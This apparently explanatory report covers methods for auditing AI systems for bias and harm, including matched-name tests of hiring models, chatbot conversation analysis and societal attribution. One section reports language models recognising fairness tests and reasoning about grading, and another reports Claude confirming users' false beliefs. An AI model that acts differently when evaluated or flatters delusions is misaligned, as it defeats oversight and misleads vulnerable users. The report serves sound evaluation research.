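In a 2019 study of the health algorithm, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing its scores with a second measure, how ill the patients were. Other assessors can likewise check whether a measure closer to the real goal differs between groups among people with the same score. An employer that trains a model on managers' ratings, for instance, could check whether salespeople from group B sell more than those from group A with the same rating. Labels that record past selection, such as the lists of current employees that pymetrics used, need particular care.

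Using an early substitute for a delayed outcome can introduce wrong labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes health researchers using billing codes in place of clinical outcomes, and readmission within 30 days in place of outcomes at 90 days. A lender might similarly use a missed payment as an early sign of default. If group B's borrowers miss payments more often but usually catch up, the lender will wrongly label many of them as defaulters. The lender should compare the early label with the final outcome in each group as soon as it has enough completed loans.

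### What a clinical monitoring proposal requires

Dolin and colleagues want formal statistical tests to replace the occasional manual checks they say are common in hospitals. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

Under this proposal, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed since before it adopted the model. If they have, it tests whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a preset margin or below a minimum standard. It then looks for the groups of patients most affected.

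The hospital needs confirmed diagnoses from before and after the model's introduction, a margin that doctors consider clinically meaningful, and a limit on false alarms. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, and the hospital tolerates a fall of 5 points. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the hospital would need about 620 confirmed cases from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that the fall exceeds the margin. To run the same test on a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it would need that many cases from the group alone, or about 6,200 overall from each period.

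Dolin and colleagues suggest reducing this burden by having doctors label the most informative cases, such as those the model is least certain about. The hospital would have to correct for how it chose the cases, since a model tends to make more mistakes when it is uncertain. Their position paper leaves open how best to obtain labels and identify the patients affected.

Testing the inputs first creates another risk. Testing for a change in the link between inputs and outcomes also requires labels, so a hospital might check only the inputs and never test performance. It would then miss the kind of change that Lafrance and colleagues simulated. The hospital could reduce this risk by confirming the diagnoses of a small random sample of patients every month, whatever the first test shows.

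### What an organisation can report without labels

An organisation can measure selection rates, impact ratios and gaps in scores without outcome labels. It can also report how often its staff overrule the model for each group and how often appeals succeed, although the people who appeal may not be typical. Solozobov suggests tracking how often different models disagree about the same case. A rise in disagreement can help the organisation decide where to look first, but it doesn't show which model is wrong.

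Each report should give the share of decisions in each group with a known outcome. In the lending example, the shares are 60% for group A and 40% for group B, so readers can see that the lender knows less about the group it rejects more often. Estimated error rates should appear with the date of the last calibration and the assumption that the link between inputs and outcomes has not changed since then. If the employer has not followed up any applicants, its entry for the equalized odds difference should be "not measured", because readers could mistake a blank or a zero for a good result.

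## Testing a system with matched inputs

An assessor who has no outcome labels and doesn't know applicants' real groups can still test a system by writing the applications. In a matched-input test, the assessor sends the system inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions. Because the assessor chooses the names and makes the applications in each pair equally good, the assessor doesn't need to infer anyone's group or know who would have done the job well.

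The method comes from correspondence studies, in which researchers answer real job advertisements with fictitious applications. In the best-known one, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan applied for 1,112 jobs in Boston and Chicago. For each job, they sent two applications under names that sound Black, such as Lakisha and Jamal, and two under names that sound white, such as Emily and Greg. According to *Audits as Evidence* (2019), which reanalysed the data, the callback rate was 3.1 percentage points lower for the Black names. Applications with white names received about 50% more callbacks.

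### Building the pairs and measuring the gap

The employer in the example could test its screening model like this:

1. Write applications that resemble real ones, including strong, weak and borderline candidates.
2. Make two copies of each and change only the name. Use many names for each group, so that no single name drives the result.
3. Send the copies separately and in random order, through the same software that real applications pass through.
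4. Count the pairs in which the two decisions differ.

A human recruiter would notice two résumés that were identical except for the name, so correspondence studies send different résumés and assign the names at random. Software that scores each application separately can be tested with more closely matched résumés.

Let *n* be the number of pairs, *b* the number in which the model recommends only the group A copy, and *c* the number in which it recommends only the group B copy. Then

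gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

standard error = √[*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*]/*n*.

Suppose the employer sends 400 pairs. The model recommends both copies in 200 pairs, neither in 140, only the group A copy in 40 and only the group B copy in 20. It therefore recommends 60% of group A copies and 55% of group B copies, a gap of 5 points with a 95% interval of about 1 to 9 points. If the employer had compared 400 applications from group A with 400 unrelated ones from group B and found the same rates, the interval would have run from −2 to 12 points, and the employer couldn't have ruled out chance. Pairing narrows the interval because it removes differences in application strength from the comparison.

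If several pairs go to the same job, their results may be related, in which case the formula will make the estimate look too precise. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) sent four pairs for each job advertisement and calculated their intervals by resampling whole advertisements instead of single pairs.

Some models also give different answers to the same application, in which case the assessor should send some applications twice under the same name to see how much the answers vary. The gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average about 2.25 times the difference between two, so comparing them directly can make noise look like a disparity. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe making this mistake in *AgentFairBench*. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores of six groups with the difference between two identical runs and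 took a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity, when most of the apparent disparity was noise.

### What the test shows about cause

The employer's real records show a 15-point gap between the groups but not its cause. In the test, only the names differed, so the names caused the 5-point gap. If the test applications are typical, names account for about a third of the gap in the records, and other differences between the applicants account for the rest.

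Those other differences may still amount to discrimination. A model that deducts points for a gap in employment would deduct them from both copies, so the test would show no difference. Matched inputs can reveal disparate treatment, but the employer still needs its selection rates to find disparate impact. The test also works only if the system reads the signal being changed. Swapping names would have revealed nothing about the pymetrics models, which scored how people played games.

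### The experiment on 108 large employers

The best design to copy is the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues used as a comparison for the pymetrics data. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, and aimed to send four pairs of applications for each job. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one.

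The researchers used about 500 full names for each combination of race and sex, and never used a name twice at the same company. They assigned ages, schools and work histories at random, and left a day or two between pairs to avoid detection. Then they recorded whether the employer phoned, emailed or texted within 30 days.

Employers contacted 25.1% of the white applicants and 23.0% of the Black ones, but the gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating, while limiting expected false alarms to 5% of those named. Men and women received about the same number of contacts overall, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

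These differences varied little with the vendor software that companies used for their hiring websites, which suggests that screening algorithms did not cause them. Most of the experiment also took place before employers could use today's language models.

Even 1,000 applications give only a rough estimate of the gap in contact rates at one company. With 500 from each group and a contact rate of 24%, chance would typically move the gap by about 2.7 percentage points if the applications were independent, which is more than the average gap. A follow-up by the same researchers, *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), therefore sorted 97 of the companies into a few broad grades instead of ranking them individually. Anyone who plans to name an employer or vendor based on such a test should be similarly cautious.

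### Tests of language models that rate résumés

A language model can read thousands of applications in the time a recruiter takes to read a few, so researchers have run many of these tests on models. In 2024 Wilson and Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can match résumés to jobs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), a survey of the field, still cites Wilson and Caliskan's study as confirmation that newer systems reproduce the race and gender disparities of older ones, but later results don't support such a general conclusion.

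Gao and colleagues gave 14 models candidate profiles for about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked whether to call each candidate back. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details an employer might include in its instructions, such as a description of the company's culture. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five current models rate, shortlist and rank candidates. Keita and colleagues asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions.

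| Study | What the model decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Whether to call the candidate back | The only model from 2023 favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Later models showed no clear gap or favoured Black names (by up to 3.0 points) and women (by up to 5.8) |
| Karvonen and Marks | Whether to interview, given realistic company details | Gaps of up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates |
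| Vohra and Ravikiran | A rating, a shortlisting decision and a ranking | No racial or gender gap survived correction for multiple tests |
| Keita and colleagues | A salary estimate | Men's versions averaged 1.0% to 2.8% more |

### Why the results disagree

Some of the disagreement is between generations of models. In Gao and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini from 2026 showed no clear gap. The researchers suggest that developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then improved. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023 and did not examine how any of the models was trained. They also describe GPT-3.5-turbo's gap as larger than the 1.6-point gap they give for human employers. The gap reported in the original experiment on employers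 was 2.1 points, almost identical to the model's.

Realistic context can reveal bias that a simple prompt doesn't. Karvonen and Marks tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, and found little bias when the prompt contained only a candidate and a basic task. They found more when they added a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in the simple setting but not in the realistic one. The models also gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, so their written reasoning didn't reveal the bias.

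Vohra and Ravikiran's result doesn't contradict this, because they used minimal prompts and only 12 basic profiles for hiring. They also tested newer models, and these two studies don't show whether realistic details would produce a gap in those models too. The employer should therefore test its model with its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off, rather than rely on a published result for a model of the same name.

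The result also depends on what the model is asked. Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model called women back 2.1 points more often than men, while Keita and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model estimated higher salaries for men. The two studies may have tested different versions, but a single model could also favour women for interviews and suggest lower pay for them. An assessor should test every decision the employer delegates to the model.

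Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns in the résumés, and also the words used to describe the applicant. A man might be called "technical" and a woman "understanding", because people often describe men and women in such terms. When the researchers separated the effects of these two kinds of change, the name, title and pronouns accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap where their effect was detectable, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. The full gap may be closer to what real applicants experience, but an employer that reported it as the effect of gender alone would overstate that effect.

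Different signals of the same group can produce opposite results. For *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice, indicating the user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an outright statement. GPT-5.2 gave more favourable legal answers to Black users with some of these signals and to white users with others. Names from three different lists produced nearly identical patterns, so a tester would need to add other kinds of signal, rather than more names, to find this inconsistency.

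Small flaws in a test can also create the appearance of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's ranking at least as much as any demographic signal. In the same study, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. But the two groups had received different applications, and the effect almost disappeared when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications. Reports that wording changes a model's bias deserve the same check. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of a prompt. This shows that wording can matter, but a change in the overall rate doesn't establish that the gap between groups changed.

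### How OpenAI tested ChatGPT with different names

A chatbot usually gives advice or writes text, so there may be no favourable decision to count. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's ChatGPT responds differently to users with different names. ChatGPT can store a user's name, so the researchers took the first message of a real chat and generated new responses as if the user had another name. They did not replay whole conversations, because a different first response might have changed what the user wrote next.

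The researchers then used a language model to compare responses to the same message under typically male and female names. The model flagged differences that reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as ChatGPT advising John to become a doctor and Mary to become a nurse. ChatGPT's answers vary even when the name stays the same, so some pairs will reverse the stereotype. The researchers subtracted the number of reversed pairs from the number that fit a stereotype. For example, if 3 pairs in 1,000 fit a stereotype and 2 reversed it, the net rate would be 0.1%.

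The net rate for gender was below 0.1% across a random sample of English messages, but it was higher for open-ended requests. When users asked for a story, the rate for GPT-3.5-turbo was above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on every type of task. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or clarity of the responses.

These figures depend on the grader. Its ratings of gender stereotypes agreed closely with those of a diverse group of people, but its ratings of racial stereotypes agreed less well, so the low rates reported for race are weaker evidence. The test also can't detect bias against the way someone writes, because only the name changes.

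OpenAI still uses a version of this test. Its system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) describes more than 600 prompts that had produced high rates of bias in an earlier model. The user gives a name in the first message and then asks for something, such as a fairy tale, and GPT-4o grades the responses. OpenAI divides the result by ten because it chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal use. The published score is therefore an estimate that depends on that factor, not a rate observed among users. Difficult prompts are useful for comparing models because they produce bias often enough to count, but the 2024 method better estimates how often users encounter bias.

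### Testing who sees an advertisement

To test a social network's advertising system, the tester varies the advertisement and observes who sees it, because an outsider can't change the users' names. The tester buys advertisements for two jobs and gives both the same budget, timing and target audience, without targeting by gender. The platform's reports then show how many men and women saw each advertisement.

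Global Witness used job advertisements in the tests behind the 2025 Dutch and French rulings against Facebook. In France, women made up 93% of the audience for the preschool teaching advertisements and 6% for the mechanic advertisements. The gap between these figures is more informative than how far either is from 50%. If women used Facebook more than men, they would see more of both advertisements, but that couldn't explain an 87-point gap.

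The test shows that delivery depended on the job advertised, but it doesn't show how. The system might respond to the text, the picture, or predictions of who will click. Other advertisers might also be paying more to reach women. A tester could investigate by changing only the picture, or by removing it.

Napolitano recounts that Meta defended its search for interested users by comparing it to a sports brand advertising in a sports magazine instead of a gardening one. Differences in interest might well explain part of the gap. But anyone can buy a sports magazine, whereas a woman who wants to be a mechanic may never find out that Facebook didn't show her the job ad. Other investigators have found similar patterns in who sees job advertisements in Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

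The test measures only who sees the advertisement. It doesn't show how many of the women who missed it would have applied, or whether they found the job elsewhere.

### Names and invented applicants

Names also suggest social class, so a model's lower score for a name may reflect the family background it implies. Kline and colleagues found no clear evidence that employers treated some first names better than others within the same race and sex. For tests of language models, *FairFund-Bench* (2026) uses 40 full names that people had rated as about equally competent and hardworking. This makes it less likely that a gap reflects assumptions about ability, but the names may still suggest different incomes. Morla and colleagues found that the social status a name conveyed closely followed the race it conveyed. A tester can't remove this overlap completely, so they should report the gap as a response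 to the names.

Invented applicants also differ from real ones. Most real people don't have names chosen to be distinctive, and a test built around well-qualified candidates can miss bias against borderline ones. The employer can reduce this problem by basing its test on past applications, with identifying details removed. It must also check for details other than the name that signal race. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges over those linked to mostly white ones, even when the résumé was otherwise anonymous. If a copy with a white name still lists a historically Black college, the two signals will conflict.

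### The human stage

The employer's test, like a monitor at the model's endpoint, doesn't show what recruiters do with the recommendations. A correspondence study covers the model and the recruiters together, but doesn't show which of them caused a gap. It also usually ends when the employer contacts the applicant, because a fictitious person can't attend an interview. The employer could combine the two methods by sending test applications through the model and then asking recruiters to assess a sample of applications without telling them which are real. It should mark the test applications in its log and leave them out when it calculates selection rates.

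### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of an application under names that signalled different races. The models ranked them equally every time. When the researchers later asked what such requests were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The models also gave equal ranks to copies that differed only in a hobby, so these results don't prove that they were hiding a preference, but a test that always produces a tie can't detect bias.

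The researchers then disguised the test by mixing candidates of different quality and varying which race had the stronger profile. When the models answered in their own words, they now identified it as a test of bias only 2% of the time. Given a list of possible purposes, they chose fairness 70% of the time, but they also chose it 74% of the time for requests with no demographic contrast. A tester who includes the right answer in a list of options will therefore overestimate how often models recognise a test.

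The problem of models recognizing tests may grow. OpenAI reports that, in a set of evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about how it would be graded more often than its predecessor did, but that it did so very rarely in simulations of ordinary use. The employer should send each test application separately, among real ones. If the model keeps any memory of earlier applications, the employer should send the two applications in a pair at least a day apart.

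### Access for outside testers

The employer can run its test whenever the vendor releases a new version, if the contract gives it access. Outsiders have fewer options. They can test a language model that anyone can pay to use, but not the private instructions and cut-offs that an employer adds to it. Kline and colleagues had to leave some companies out of parts of their experiment because of new technical barriers on those companies' job websites. Advertising tests depend on the platform to report who saw each advertisement.

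Researchers with access to real records can do studies that matched inputs don't allow, such as following one applicant across many employers. pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that required them to keep some company information confidential but did not let the company edit or veto their findings. Their access ended in December 2025. They want policymakers to create other ways for independent researchers to study hiring systems without needing a vendor's consent.

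## Estimating harm from chatbot conversations

Unlike the employer's screening model, a general-purpose chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude has no selection rate to monitor. It might help with a tax return in one conversation and a divorce in the next. Name-swapped tests can show whether a chatbot answers some groups differently, but not what happens to the people who use it.

The harm may also build up slowly. A chatbot that agrees once that a user's sister is being unfair probably does little damage, but if it agrees every night for a year, the user may stop speaking to her.

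An assessor can't work out how many people a chatbot harms from the share of harmful conversations alone. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful and each user has 200 conversations a year. If the harmful ones occur at random, about 18% of users will have at least one during the year. But they could also all come from 0.5% of users, each of whom has 40 harmful conversations a year. An assessor who sees only isolated conversations can't tell these situations apart.

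### How Clio analyses conversations

Chatbot companies have records of users' conversations, but these include private details about illnesses, debts and affairs, and there are far too many conversations for staff to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool, now called Anthropic Insights, that Anthropic built to read conversations using language models. Analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations and the size of each group.

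Suppose a user names a landlord who won't return her deposit, asks what to do, and then asks for a soup recipe. Clio might summarise the conversation as a request for advice on recovering a deposit and group it with similar ones under a label such as "advise on disputes with landlords". The analyst would learn how common such requests are, but not the landlord's name, and probably not that the user also asked for a recipe.

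| Step | What Clio does | What the analyst loses |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Draws conversations from consumer accounts | Business use, and any link between one person's conversations |
| Summarise | Has a model answer a set question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted | Sarcasm, slang and some of the requests in long conversations |
| Remove identifying detail | Tells the model to leave out private information | Some details about public figures and organisations |
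| Group | Puts similar summaries together | Secondary topics, because each conversation goes into only one group |
| Label | Has a model describe each group from a sample of its summaries | Differences between conversations in the same group |
| Report | Drops groups with too few conversations or accounts, and descriptions that contain private information | Rare harms, however serious |

Tamkin and colleagues had people check some of these steps. The reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their group. In a test on about 19,500 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar number of artificial conversations about harmful topics. The researchers believe this was partly because those conversations were of lower quality.

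Those tests mostly measured whether Clio could identify a topic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the figures don't apply to judgements about a user's emotions or the model's behaviour, which an assessor of harm needs most. It also warns that the wording of a question can produce false findings of harm. If an analyst asks what the chatbot did wrong in each conversation, the model doing the analysis will find a fault in every one. The labels can then exaggerate the fault, because the instructions for writing them favour clear descriptions of harm. A group of conversations in which Claude simply agreed with users might be labelled "uncritical sycophancy".

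Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use the groups to learn what kinds of problems occur, and to use a classifier to estimate how often they occur. A classifier is a model that sorts each conversation into fixed categories. One of the categories should be "nothing notable".

The last step in the table causes the most serious loss for an assessor, because a harm that affects very few people may never form a group that meets the minimum size. When Anthropic's safety staff investigate misuse, they turn off this minimum and can trace results to individual accounts, so the tool finds more but protects users' privacy less.

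Even the full set of protections may not prevent leaks. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks with data it planned to publish, and they couldn't identify any users. However, in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They doubt that the audit rules out such a leak.

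### Why rare harms are hard to count

Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |

The classifier flags about 1.1% of conversations, 11 times the true share, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. An assessor who knows both error rates can still recover the true share:

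true share = (flagged share − false positive rate)/(true positive rate − false positive rate)

Here that is (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 0.1%.

The numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false positive rate causes a large error in the estimate. If the assessor believed the false positive rate was 0.9%, the estimate would be 0.21%, more than double the true value, and if they believed it was 1.1%, the estimate would be below zero. Errors in the true positive rate matter much less. If the classifier actually caught 80% of harmful conversations instead of the assumed 90%, the estimate would fall only to 0.09%.

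Few assessors can measure a false positive rate that precisely. If people read 1,000 harmless conversations and found that the classifier had flagged 10, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%. They would have to read about 150,000 to know the rate within 0.05 percentage points.

Reviewing only flagged conversations takes much less work. If reviewers read 500 of the 1,089 flagged conversations, chosen at random, they would find about 41 harmful ones. After allowing for the 10% of harmful conversations that the classifier misses, the assessor could estimate that between about 0.07% and 0.13% of all conversations are harmful. The weakness of this method is that it relies on the 10% miss rate, which is hard to measure because reviewers would need to read nearly 10,000 unflagged conversations to find a single harmful one.

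Either method requires people to read private conversations, which tools like Clio are designed to avoid. To check one of its analyses, Anthropic had people review only conversations that users had chosen to share, for example by submitting feedback. The classifier's error rates could differ in conversations that users didn't share.

Error rates that differ between groups can also create a false disparity. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful in both English and Spanish, but the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless English conversations and 1.5% of harmless Spanish ones. It would flag 1.1% of English conversations and 1.6% of Spanish ones. Correcting both figures with the English error rate would make the disparity worse, because the estimate for Spanish would be 0.66%, more than six times the true rate. An assessor therefore needs separate error rates for each language or group.

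### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column of the table applies its percentages to 800 million weekly users, roughly the number ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate weekly users |
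|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

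OpenAI calls these initial estimates and acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. It gives no sample size or error rates, so nobody outside the company can correct the estimates with the formula above. This omission is serious when the estimated rates are so low, especially for a count of users. Suppose an assessor counts a user once the classifier flags one message, and each user sends 50 messages a week. If the classifier wrongly flags one message in 100,000, it will wrongly count 0.05% of users, equal to most of OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania. OpenAI's method may avoid this problem, but the published figures don't show whether it does.

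### Claude and users' own judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that could weaken people's judgement or control over their lives. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs about reality, the user handed over moral judgements to Claude, or Claude largely took over decisions that depended on the user's values.

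A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the potential for harm in the rest, from "none" to "severe". The most common severe rating was for potential to distort beliefs, which applied to 0.076% of conversations. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for harm of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

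The study reports more validation than OpenAI's. The screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations it should have kept, and more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a person's. But the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every moderate case as severe would still be within one level on those cases. The severe rate of 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the model wrongly rated just 0.05% of the other conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the 1,140 would be mistakes.

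The study's narrow confidence intervals account for chance in which conversations the researchers sampled, but not for the model misclassifying them. For example, the study reports signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. Sharma and colleagues say that the results are not precise measurements.

Anthropic's public summary of the study makes the severe cases sound worse than the ratings can show. It describes severe potential as a user's independent judgement being "fundamentally compromised", but the instructions to the model allow a severe rating for a single reply that confirms a very implausible belief when the stakes are high. Such a reply may be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the user has lost the ability to judge it.

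Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations from one week and reported that about 0.002% contained requests that broke the company's rules on elections. That is about five conversations, so by chance alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005%. A classifier that wrongly flagged one conversation in 100,000 would also produce two or three of the five. The figure is good evidence that such requests were rare among the conversations analysed, but it would be a poor baseline for judging whether they doubled by election day.

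### From a conversation to a harm

Even a perfect classifier would measure only what people typed. Someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal plans may have had them for months, and ChatGPT's reply may have persuaded them to call a friend. OpenAI's percentages therefore estimate the share of people who may be in crisis, not the share whom ChatGPT harmed.

OpenAI also estimates that an update to its model cut the share of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in difficult mental health conversations. That figure is closer to something the company controls, but it doesn't show how users fared afterwards. The replies themselves are also hard to judge. When mental health clinicians rated the same replies as desirable or undesirable, they agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

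Some conversations contain evidence of what happened next. Sharma and colleagues found users who had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, then came back to say they regretted it, and often felt that it hadn't sounded like them. But this evidence is missing when people don't return or don't realise that anything went wrong. Most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship, still held the belief. The researchers conclude that their counts of actual harm are probably too low. That is reasonable for harms that leave no trace in the conversation, but false positives could inflate the counts.

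A company that relied on user ratings to detect this harm could mistake harmful conversations for good service. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

Potential harm also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have become worse, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

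To find out whether a chatbot causes harm, researchers need to know how similar people fare without it, or with a different version. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of extended use, neither of which found clear long-term benefits to well-being. Such trials are much better evidence of causation than conversation logs, but they are usually too small to detect a harm that affects one person in a thousand.

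### Companies measuring their own products

In all three of these studies, the company whose product was being studied chose the definition of harm, ran the classifier and decided what to publish. The results may still be correct, and Anthropic published findings that reflect badly on Claude, along with the instructions it gave its classifier. But a company has an interest in a low figure, and can get one by narrowing a definition or raising a threshold. Readers also can't tell how many other analyses the company ran but didn't publish.

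Outsiders have had little access to data on chatbot conversations. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic believed this was the first arrangement of its kind. Its contracts let it review the work for privacy, misuse risks, confidential information and accuracy, but did not let it block unwelcome findings. It altered or withheld less than 5% of the categories in each study.

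The pilot let the researchers choose their own questions but not independently check the answers. Anthropic selected the partners, drew the samples and ran the analysis, and the researchers never saw any of the Claude conversations. They had to test their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data does. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic removed all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that the wording had led the model to answer incorrectly.

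Asking users directly provides a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users discussed their hopes and fears about AI. Anthropic also says it may combine interview answers with summaries of how the same people use Claude, which could show whether the two agree. However, people who stopped using Claude after a bad experience are unlikely to take part, and Anthropic still holds both sets of data.

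An independent survey would avoid that last problem, but like a classifier, it could produce more false reports than true ones. If a chatbot had seriously harmed 0.1% of 10,000 respondents, 10 people would have a harm to report. If 1% of the others ticked the wrong box, they would add about 100 false reports. The survey should therefore ask for details, and researchers should follow up with everyone who reports serious harm.

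Donated conversations are probably the best available check. With people's consent, independent researchers could read their full histories, see whether a problem built up over time, and ask what happened afterwards. Volunteers won't be typical, and people may leave out the conversations that embarrass them most, so researchers can't use donations to establish how common a harm is among all users. But if 2,000 people each donated 200 conversations and 0.1% were harmful, researchers would have about 400 harmful conversations to study. They could run a classifier on these using Anthropic's published instructions and measure how many it missed.

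## Attributing changes in society to an AI system

Societal harm can reach people who never dealt with an AI system, such as a graduate who can't find a first job because firms now give that work to AI. Conversation logs and hiring records don't cover these people. An assessor could look for this harm in national statistics, but a change that follows the arrival of AI may have another cause. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after US interest rates began to rise and while employers were still adjusting to the end of the pandemic. The assessor can't fully separate these causes because that would require observing the same country over the same years without AI.

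### Finding a comparison

The best substitute is a random holdout, in which an organisation withholds the system from a randomly chosen share of people. A job-search website could give 95% of its users an AI adviser and withhold it from the other 5% for a year. Only chance decides who gets the adviser, so if those users find work more often, the adviser is probably the reason. However, this measures the effect on users, not on society, because users with the adviser may be getting jobs that other people would have had. Randomly choosing whole towns instead of individuals captures more of this competition, because people mostly compete for jobs with others nearby.

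Many organisations introduce a system in stages, so places that get it later can serve as the comparison. The usual method is difference-in-differences:

effect = (change where the system is in use) − (change where it is not yet in use).

Suppose employers in one group of towns give their customer service work to an AI agent in January, and employers in a second group plan to do so a year later. Each group of towns has 10,000 residents aged 22 to 25.

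| | Employed before | Employed a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early towns | 7,000 | 6,600 | −400 |
| Late towns | 6,800 | 6,700 | −100 |

The estimated effect is −400 − (−100), or a loss of 300 jobs. This estimate assumes that without the agent, employment would have changed by the same amount in both groups, though they don't need to start at the same level. Nobody can observe that directly, but the assessor can check whether employment changed by similar amounts in both groups in earlier years. Choosing the order of the rollout at random makes the assumption more plausible.

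The method gives a wrong estimate when effects spill over between the groups. Suppose 100 of the young people who lost jobs in the early towns start commuting to jobs in the late towns that local young people would otherwise have had. Each commuter raises the figure for the early towns by one and lowers the figure for the late towns by one, so the early towns now have 6,700 young people in work and the late towns have 6,600. The changes are −300 and −200, so the estimated loss is only 100 jobs, although the agent eliminated 300.

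Spillover can also produce a false effect. If firms with the agent win enough business to move 100 jobs from the late towns to the early ones, the estimated gain will be 200 jobs even though the total hasn't changed. Assessors can reduce the problem by choosing comparison towns beyond commuting distance, but if anyone can use a chatbot, there may be no unaffected place to choose.

In a staggered rollout, the early towns also stop being a fair comparison once the late towns get the agent, because the early towns may still be losing jobs to it. If the late towns lose 300 jobs to the agent in the second year and the early towns lose another 200, comparing them will show a loss of only 100.

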